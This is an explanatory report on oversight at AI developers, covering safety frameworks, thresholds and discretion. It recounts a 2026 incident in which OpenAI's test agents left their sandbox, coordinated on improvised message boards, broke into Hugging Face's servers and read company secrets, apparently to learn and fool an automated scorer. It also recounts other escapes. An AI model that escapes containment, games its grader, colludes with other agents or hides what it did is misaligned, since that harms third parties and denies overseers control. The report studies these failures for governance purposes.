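# Why internal oversight fails at AI developers: discretion, accountability and incentives

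## What is internal oversight at an AI developer, and when has it failed?

Internal oversight is the set of people, bodies and procedures through which an AI developer checks its own decisions about risk and can stop them. It matters most at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their own staff measure how dangerous a new model is, choose its safeguards and decide whether work on it continues. Legislators in California and the European Union have begun to set duties in this area, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with those duties. It kept its older, voluntary policy as the basis for handling the most serious risks.

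An oversight failure is a case in which this checking did not detect, challenge or stop a decision or activity it was meant to catch, whether or not harm followed. Known cases vary widely in seriousness. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of safety tests three days late, which it lists among its own lapses (Anthropic, 2026). In a more serious case in the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026).

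### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Most rules that internal overseers apply come from a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and which safeguards they require. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first framework that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and eight named conditions under which the company would halt development.

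A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework commits the company to stronger safeguards before it goes further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, for example, a model counts as High if it can automate whole attacks against "reasonably hardened" targets, and as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them during development. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards.

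Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment as well as measurement. OpenAI's staff run automated tests with scores fixed in advance, but the company also relies on what it calls holistic judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

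### Who decides

The safety teams, who are below the executives, build the tests, run them and write up the results. The table shows how the next steps differ between OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the test reports and recommends a course | In-house experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it |
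| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy |
| Who looks over the decision | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, who receive the decision after approval |
| Who else can block or undo it | The board may reverse it | The board and the Trust must approve the report when the case leans heavily on marginal risk |
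| Who changes the policy | The advisory group recommends, the chief executive or a delegate decides | The chief executive and the officer propose, the board approves after consulting the Trust |

Marginal risk is the danger that a company's models add to what rivals' models already pose. A developer that cites low marginal risk is arguing, roughly, that holding back would not make the world much safer. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, treats the extra approval as a commitment for special cases. That is fair, because in ordinary cases the two Anthropic executives decide and the board learns of the decision afterwards.

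Stop authority is the power to order a halt, rather than only advise one. Under the written rules, OpenAI's advisory group can advise against a release but cannot stop it, though its advice may carry great weight in practice. OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms.

### One model, from training to release

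OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

A developer can first stop a model before or during training. Nobody yet knows how the model will behave, so engineers keep it in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and somebody has to judge whether the sandbox is secure enough for that model. OpenAI's 2025 framework only partly covered this stage. It applied mainly to deployments, though the company would select a checkpoint during development for review if it forecast a severe risk before release. That gap became pressing in August 2026, when the company reported in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The same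 day, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has also shown that it can stop at this stage. It paused frontier training in September and restarted on 1 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

Next, employees start using the model for real work. This is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. A developer has its most advanced systems before anyone else does, and one of the most valuable ways to use them is for research on the next model. Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, argue that companies may increasingly keep their best systems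 in-house for that reason. In April 2025, they judged that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent.

That verdict was a little harsh even then, and it is less accurate now. OpenAI's framework from the same month covered agents used only internally if they represented a substantial advance in capability, and left doubtful cases to the advisory group. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, it also required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) before large-scale internal use. Anthropic now promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. But publication gives outsiders no chance to refuse the company's decision, and because the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, staff may already have been using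 the model for some time.

The written procedure is most detailed for release decisions. Safety staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report. The advisory group reads it and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper investigation. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report listing the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, request more evidence or propose tighter conditions, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. OpenAI recently said no at this stage too, holding back a model called GPT‑6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The question can reopen after release, for example if the company wants to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and let anyone run it.

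In its November account, OpenAI says its determinations at each stage "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group. It does not specify there which determinations must go to the group or who signs off on the rest.

### Discretion, accountability and incentives

Each of these decision points involves discretion, which is the room a decision-maker has to choose, interpret, waive or rewrite a rule. When a model under test breaks into a set of computers, someone at OpenAI must decide whether those computers were "reasonably hardened", and whether the model meets the High threshold can depend on the answer. Anthropic's policy explicitly assigns judgement calls on interpretation to its Responsible Scaling Officer. Some discretion is unavoidable because the rules predate the systems they govern. Stricter drafting would not remove it, because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, a fixed trigger moves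 the discretion into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences for it. An executive who approves a release over a written warning and files her reasons is accountable if the board reads them and can reverse the release, order repairs or replace her. If her reasons are only filed, she has explained the decision but is not accountable for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person on every consequential decision, but concede that "the name is decoration" where the record can change nothing.

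An incentive is a reward or penalty that makes one choice more attractive to a person or company. Anthropic publishes safety goals partly to force through work that needs sacrifices from several parts of the company and that, in its words, "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". A manager with a launch date has an incentive to delay such work by a quarter.

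In practice, discretion, incentives and weak accountability interact. Suppose a borderline test score arrives a week before launch. The executive has the discretion to read it as a pass, the launch gives her a reason to, and because accountability is weak, she would face few consequences for doing so.

### What an overseer needs

Even with sensible rules and honest executives, oversight can achieve nothing if the person responsible for checking is in no position to check. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, an overseer needs information about what is going on, authority to act on it, independence from pressure by those whose work is under review, and time, meaning that the other three must be in place while action can still change the outcome. They draw this list from governance theory and from practice in fields such as banking and aviation, and they acknowledge that theory cannot show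 their proposed remedies would work. The list is still useful as a checklist because it shows that different overseers lack different things.

OpenAI's advisory group should be well informed, because it receives the test reports directly. But it has little authority, and its independence is doubtful because the people it advises also appoint it. The board can overturn a decision and is further removed from the product schedule, but much of what its committee knows comes from management's reports. If the board starts reviewing a decision only after it is made, it also has to act before the decision's effects are felt. Each body depends on the other for what it lacks, so both can fail if a warning never passes from one to the other.

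The requirement people most easily overlook is that information must reach the people in charge in time. In the 2026 incident at OpenAI, engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic in May, but the company grasped its wider significance only in a July audit. Staff can therefore have evidence of a problem two months before anyone in charge knows about it.

### Broken safeguards, failed oversight and bad luck

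The first reports of an incident at an AI developer usually describe a machine doing something it should not have done, which does not by itself establish an oversight failure. Technical safeguards, such as sandboxes and filters, can fail while oversight works. According to OpenAI's account in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a model in training got through one of these safeguards in September 2026 and reached the live internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, so the checking behind the safeguard worked. But if an earlier review was responsible for finding such weaknesses, its failure to catch this one was also an oversight failure.

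A case at Anthropic looks different because the evidence was already in the company's own records. OpenAI's disclosure of its incident prompted Anthropic to scan roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own model evaluations. It found three episodes, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. A technical boundary had failed here too, but this was also an oversight failure by the definition above, because the checks in place at the time had apparently not detected what they existed to detect.

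Sound decisions can still turn out badly. A developer might test a model thoroughly, state what it does not know, answer its internal critics in writing and release the model with strong safeguards. Six months later, a criminal finds a way round those safeguards that no tester had imagined. People come to harm, but the oversight may have done everything anyone could reasonably ask of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge such a case by whether the record made beforehand shows that staff disclosed the evidence and the decision-maker answered the warnings. Judging by outcome alone rewards the wrong habits, and they compare it to judging a surgeon by his death rate, which he can keep low by turning away the sickest patients. If a company kept no record at the time, neither it nor anyone else can easily tell afterwards whether its gamble was reasonable or careless.

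So harm can occur even when oversight has worked, because every approval accepts some remaining risk. Oversight can also fail without causing harm, if the thing nobody checked happened to be safe. Anthropic's 2024 lapses are an example. Besides running tests late, Anthropic left out of some evaluations basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason step by step. Omitting them can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk to the safety of its models, and it may well have been right, but it was assessing its own lapses.

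## What went wrong in the 2026 Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. AI agents running on those models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. No human directed the individual steps. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product, though OpenAI ran it here with fewer safeguards than customers get. The other, which drove most of the attack, was a research prototype that only a few staff used and OpenAI did not intend to release.

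Most of the public record comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical report, which includes a detailed timeline. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR's report covers the agents, and nearly everything known about the people involved, including what they saw and when, comes from OpenAI.

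### The scale of the attack

The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program by exploiting one specified flaw. Some of its 898 tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved, and according to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. Agents given an impossible task tended to look for ways to cheat.

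OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave notes for one another on a shared internal server. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 agents went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly took part.

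According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The two August reports differ on why the agents did it. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal the solutions. METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, thought the agent he had traced "wasn't trying to break things". The difference matters little for judging the oversight, because nobody had authorised any of what the agents did.

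Some of these findings are more reliable than others. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no fee but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they received, many of which were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR caught those agents making errors, expects that it missed others, and could not rule out that the model lied. The figure of 1,200 is probably among the more reliable, because a plain text search for traces of the message board found 1,196 matching transcripts. Claims about what the agents under investigation were trying to do depend much more on the model's interpretation of the transcripts.

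OpenAI also set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July. It could remove non-public information, although METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. By agreement, the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about the agents and the data, but did not try to establish who at the company had known what.

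### May and June: two sightings

The chronology that follows uses OpenAI's dates, which are in Coordinated Universal Time, so a few events fell on the previous day in California.

Agents had been misusing the shared server for weeks before the first record of anyone at OpenAI noticing. The earliest stray file dates from 20 April, and on 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a file it needed. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. Around then, "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say which team this was, how the team interpreted what it saw, or whether it told anyone.

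The account of a July audit that finally explained the May traffic comes from a brief by a United Nations scientific panel, which Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise. The closest event in OpenAI's chronology is an investigation on 19 and 20 July. But staff came across the same behaviour again in June and by then understood much of it.

On 27 June a monitoring tool warned that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using a server as an improvised message board and to get into other systems. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

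OpenAI's report gives that decision one sentence and doesn't quote anyone's reasoning. Staff may have thought the activity was harmless because it was still inside OpenAI's network, or that it was normal for hacking agents, but both explanations are guesses. It is also unclear whether they knew that agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before, since the report first mentions staff finding evidence of that in July.

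### July: repair, restart and break-in

Heavy agent activity knocked the server out late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and signs that someone had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July, staff brought a rebuilt server online, removed the login that many test runs had shared, and blocked the route the agents had used. They reported the underlying flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server software. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

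These were reasonable repairs to a hacked server, but they did not address agents that had learned to cooperate and look for ways out. OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that time or understand what the agents' communication meant. Yet OpenAI's responders had identified a message board on 27 June. The finding therefore did not reach those leaders for at least nine days, and OpenAI does not explain where it was held up.

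The repairs held for about a day. Agents reached the outside internet again at 00:06 on 8 July (still 7 July in California), and by that afternoon they had a new message board. METR dates the first message on the main board to that evening and mentions a less important board about five hours older, so the two accounts probably describe different boards.

The break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access. On 16 July, the company disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent and said it had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It did not know whose agent it was. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

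### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

The agents were discovered through a separate attack, in which agents in later test runs were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity there at 12:03 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a company store.

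Early on 20 July, staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also found login credentials for Hugging Face in files the agents had left on an outside service, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had been investigating the same intruder, and replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while cleaning up its own breach.

OpenAI was partly lucky to recognise its involvement when it did. Activity against its own systems triggered the alert of 19 July, but by OpenAI's account that activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without the alert, OpenAI might have continued to treat the breach as another company's problem, at least until Hugging Face traced the attack to its source.

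OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work using the prototype's family of models, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. On the day the full report came out, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

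### Who could have intervened

The table lists the points at which a person or body had a chance to step in.

| When | Who could have acted | What is public about why they did not |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Staff running the training | Cheating grew more common and sometimes earned the model a reward. OpenAI found the pattern only afterwards, by rereading the models' recorded reasoning |
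| Late May | The team that saw the board and the forbidden internet access | OpenAI gives no reason. The UN panel's explanation is that engineers did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | On-call responders, and anyone they advised | They judged that the run need not stop. OpenAI does not give their grounds |
| 5–7 July | Incident-response leaders, and whoever approved the restart | The leaders did not know about the message board. OpenAI does not name the person who approved the restart |
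| 8–13 July | Security and research staff | OpenAI mentions no alert in these days that reached a person |
| 13–19 July | Hugging Face, and OpenAI's security staff | Hugging Face could not tell whose agents they were. OpenAI had not connected the breach with its own tests |
| Any time before 20 July | The Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI does not say whether either body had heard of the earlier alerts |

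In the rows for 27 June and 7 July, people had evidence of misbehaving agents, but the tests continued. In most of the other cases, the people involved apparently did not know enough to face a decision. The first row is harder to classify because developers sometimes want a model to find shortcuts. OpenAI argues that this makes it difficult to draw a line between wanted and unwanted shortcuts during training.

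It is frustrating that OpenAI says nothing about the last row. It does report that its governance bodies reviewed the investigation and the repairs. Before the incident, they may have had no formal occasion to review the test, because the company's safety framework dealt mainly with deployment and nobody planned to release the model being tested. Only OpenAI can say whether anyone could have taken the June alert to them anyway.

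### Which safeguards failed, and what OpenAI promised

Network isolation was the safeguard that failed most plainly. The test runs had no direct internet access, but they could reach shared services that did. Agents from separate runs also shared a login, so they could write to the same server without having to bypass any security controls. Monitoring was incomplete too. Security tools detected unusual network behaviour twice. OpenAI also had systems for reading its models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), but used them mainly on internal coding rather than on training and tests.

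OpenAI left out other protections on purpose. To measure the models' full ability, it ran the tests without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. It also omitted the standing instructions that tell its coding agents to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. Later experiments suggested that the product settings can reduce the models' tendency to attack outside the task more than a hundredfold, though these results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself. Blocking hacking would have ruined a test of hacking skill, but it is less obvious why an instruction to stay in bounds would have.

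OpenAI's plan covers containment, monitoring, training and incident response. Risky code must now run inside stronger sandboxes, with two separate layers of network control around them. OpenAI also plans to test models for misbehaviour at every stage, including models it never releases, and to set thresholds in advance for intervening during training.

The changes to monitoring and response most directly address the human failures in the incident. OpenAI aims to extend its monitoring of chains of thought to every workload where a model can use tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within a further 30 minutes that such an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. That reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued unless somebody made a case for stopping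 it.

OpenAI claims that if this monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, given how quickly OpenAI's monitoring flagged the September escape, but METR had no remit to check it. Someone would also still have had to act on the alert, as with the one staff received on 27 June.

Parts of the plan were also unfinished in August. Under the headings "Changes made", OpenAI describes tools it "is developing", including one to shut down every test of a given type across the company. It promises to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart, but does not name anyone. A separate review of how staff respond to such incidents was still going on when the report came out.

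### The UN panel's reading

On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its own assessment, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The UN General Assembly set up the panel, which has 40 experts from all regions. The assessment draws on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, so where it agrees with OpenAI's chronology, it adds little independent confirmation.

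The brief also judges how the failures fit together. It lists breakdowns "in several layers at once: network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response", in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Monitoring and response were partly done by people, and network isolation and credential handling also reflected choices people had made when they set up the tests.

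The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), summarises two lessons. The immediate one is that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The second, which worries the panel more, is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Safeguards designed today may not work on agents that can understand and plan around them. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three came together at OpenAI.

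The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. It makes no recommendations, but sets out practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers. It also observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which matters for anyone trying to learn from this case. METR notes that agents belonging to other companies have improvised message boards too.

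## When does freedom of judgement let a developer set aside its own safety rules?

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a misbehaving test continue, apparently without breaking any written rule. Safety frameworks cover larger decisions, such as whether to keep training a model or release it. But the companies that write the frameworks also apply them, so a developer can get around its own rules in four ways. It can interpret a vague threshold so that a model falls below it. It can accept that the model has crossed the threshold but judge the safeguards good enough. It can waive a requirement in a particular case, or it can rewrite the framework.

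### Who holds each power

Safety thresholds leave a lot to interpretation. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which METR quoted in December 2025, Google DeepMind's first threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons covers models that help "low to medium resourced actors" cause additional harm "at severe scale". Somebody has to decide what counts as medium resources and how much harm is severe. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes this kind of judgement at Anthropic, and the chief executive or a delegate makes it at OpenAI.

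The same people decide whether safeguards are sufficient, though at Anthropic the chief executive makes this decision with the officer. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by the danger a model may pose "absent mitigation measures", so it too must judge how much mitigation is enough.

Explicit waivers are less common. OpenAI's framework has one for cases where a rival releases a dangerous system, and OpenAI's leadership would decide whether to use it. Anthropic needs waivers less because it describes its published safety goals as "not hard commitments". It promises to record and report any noteworthy change from the safeguards in its last Risk Report.

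All three companies can also amend their own frameworks, though Anthropic needs its board's approval and OpenAI needs its leadership's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, a group that rates AI risk management, assessed twelve companies' frameworks. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

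### Interpreting a threshold: has progress doubled?

One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research. The company will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as two years would have brought at the earlier pace, and it must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase.

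This threshold is unusually precise, but it still left room for argument. On 8 July 2026, after a question came up in discussion, Anthropic revised the wording to exclude cases where progress is steady only because AI tools are making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic wants to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, with AI speeding up the development of better AI, and concedes that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

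METR then examined the company's August Risk Report with access to private data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), put a number on the speed-up. Benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

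An honest official could read 1.9 as just short of the doubling threshold, or as close enough to meet it given the uncertainty. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. But in a safety report dated the day before the filing, it said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress.

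The distinction could still affect whether Anthropic must obtain an outside review. Anthropic must obtain one when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that the company has concluded is over the threshold. On one reading, this duty does not apply while only future models are over the threshold.

### Rewriting the rules: Anthropic's pledge to pause

The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment in February 2026. GovAI called this the policy's most significant update yet.

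Anthropic split its safety policy into measures it plans to carry out whatever its competitors do, and recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Its main reason was that one company cannot make the industry safe by pausing. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had also come to think that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid.

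An appendix still contains two promises to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model over the research-automation threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic would then delay until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have them under control. Anthropic would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good.

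Neither promise covers a close race with a careless competitor, the situation Anthropic had in mind when it dropped the pledge. In that case, Anthropic decides whether to pause, though its policy now includes a statement that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise, and some say its employees had repeatedly told them that the policy bound the company to stop. Stelling and colleagues had already raised a different worry about developers in general, that standards can weaken across the industry if companies measure their risk against competitors' risk.

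In Anthropic's defence, the old pledge was never as firm as it sounded, because Anthropic itself decided what risk was acceptable. If its executives no longer expected to keep the pledge, withdrawing it was also more honest than letting people rely on it. But Anthropic says the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". And even a pledge that executives can repeal restrains them somewhat, because employees can cite it when arguing against a launch, and repealing it in public is embarrassing.

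### Judging safeguards: the release of Astra

OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity rather than interpreting the threshold in a way that excluded it. In early August 2026, OpenAI warned that the model might be at that level, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It made the finding formal on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level, and OpenAI released it two days after the finding.

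The table compares the April 2025 framework with the company's public account of what it did.

| What the framework required at the Critical level | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whether or not the company plans a release | Strengthened monitoring, and kept many Astra and cyber research jobs on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard |
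| A halt to further development until the company has specified those safeguards | Paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, but did not announce a halt to all work on Astra |
| Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release | Strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, judged them adequate and released the model broadly |

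The second row is the doubtful one because it depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began when OpenAI first suspected that Astra was Critical, a partial pause seems to fall short of what the framework required, unless OpenAI had already specified the safeguards. If it began only with the formal finding on 1 September, the August pauses went further than the rules required. Under this second reading, a developer that controls the timing of a finding also controls when its obligations start.

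OpenAI had been gathering evidence and tightening safeguards since its first warning, so the release was less hasty than the two days between finding and release suggest. The larger problem is that outsiders had no fixed standard for judging whether the safeguards were strong enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, with significantly stronger protections, but protections can be much stronger than earlier ones and still be too weak for a Critical model.

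OpenAI was still rewriting the framework at the time because, as Axios reported, models were approaching or reaching thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI had good reason to revise it, but its decision would have been easier to check if the company had first published what it now considered sufficient for a Critical model.

### Waiving a requirement: the clause about rivals

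In the April 2025 waiver in its framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

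Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. The promise of public acknowledgement is valuable because outsiders could see whether OpenAI had kept it. The other conditions depend on OpenAI's own assessments. The last is also weaker than it may sound, because if a rival released a model with almost no protection against misuse, OpenAI could remove much of its own protection and still be the more careful of the two.

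The clause was still in place in May 2026, when OpenAI reaffirmed the framework as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten version by mid-November, so it is uncertain whether the clause will survive. The company is not known to have invoked it. Doing so requires a public acknowledgement, so the lack of one is some evidence that it has not.

When Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, it must follow stricter procedures than OpenAI, whose leadership could make its adjustment alone. Anthropic must get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, and describe what it has done to encourage government action.

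### The case for discretion

Anthropic's early rules show why a developer might want room to change its mind. Under its 2023 policy, a model able to copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. A year later, Anthropic concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not warrant those safeguards, and decided that it should prompt more testing instead. The policy had also required a full round of tests every three months. Staff found that this pushed them to put frequency ahead of quality, so the company extended the interval to six months.

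Rigid rules can also be too lenient. Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance partly because such tests might miss new dangers. A developer that could act only on those tests could not withhold a model that passed them, even if its staff had found other alarming evidence.

Suppose a developer proposes to release 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. A fixed rule blocks 8 of the dangerous models and 18 safe ones. The developer then lets a reviewer waive the rule for blocked models. A careful reviewer waives it for 15 safe models and 1 dangerous one, while a reviewer under pressure to launch waives it for 17 safe models and 5 dangerous ones.

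| | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 2 | 18 |
| Careful reviewer | 3 | 3 |
| Pressured reviewer | 7 | 1 |

The careful reviewer releases 15 safe models that would otherwise be blocked, but also one extra dangerous model. That trade is worthwhile if a dangerous release does less harm than blocking 15 safe models, but not if the danger is a catastrophe. The pressured reviewer releases four more dangerous models than the careful one and only two more safe ones, which is hard to defend on almost any weighting of these harms.

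A company choosing its rules may not know which reviewer it will get. If there is a one in four chance of getting the pressured reviewer, the expected number of additional dangerous releases doubles from one to two, while the number of safe models that discretion allows to be released barely changes. So the case for discretion depends heavily on the conditions under which people will use it.

It may also be hard to tell the two reviewers apart from their records. About 94 percent of the careful reviewer's waivers go to safe models, compared with about 77 percent of the pressured reviewer's. Either could easily have a clean record after four or five waivers, so a company that waits for an accident to find out which reviewer it has may learn too late.

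These numbers cover only the freedom to relax a rule. A reviewer who could also block models that had passed might catch one of the two dangerous models that the fixed rule missed. OpenAI used its judgement this way when it held back GPT‑6.1 Astra. Extra caution can delay something useful, but it cannot lead to the release of a dangerous model that the rule would have stopped. This is a good reason to let staff tighten safeguards freely but make it harder for them to loosen safeguards.

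### Measurable thresholds

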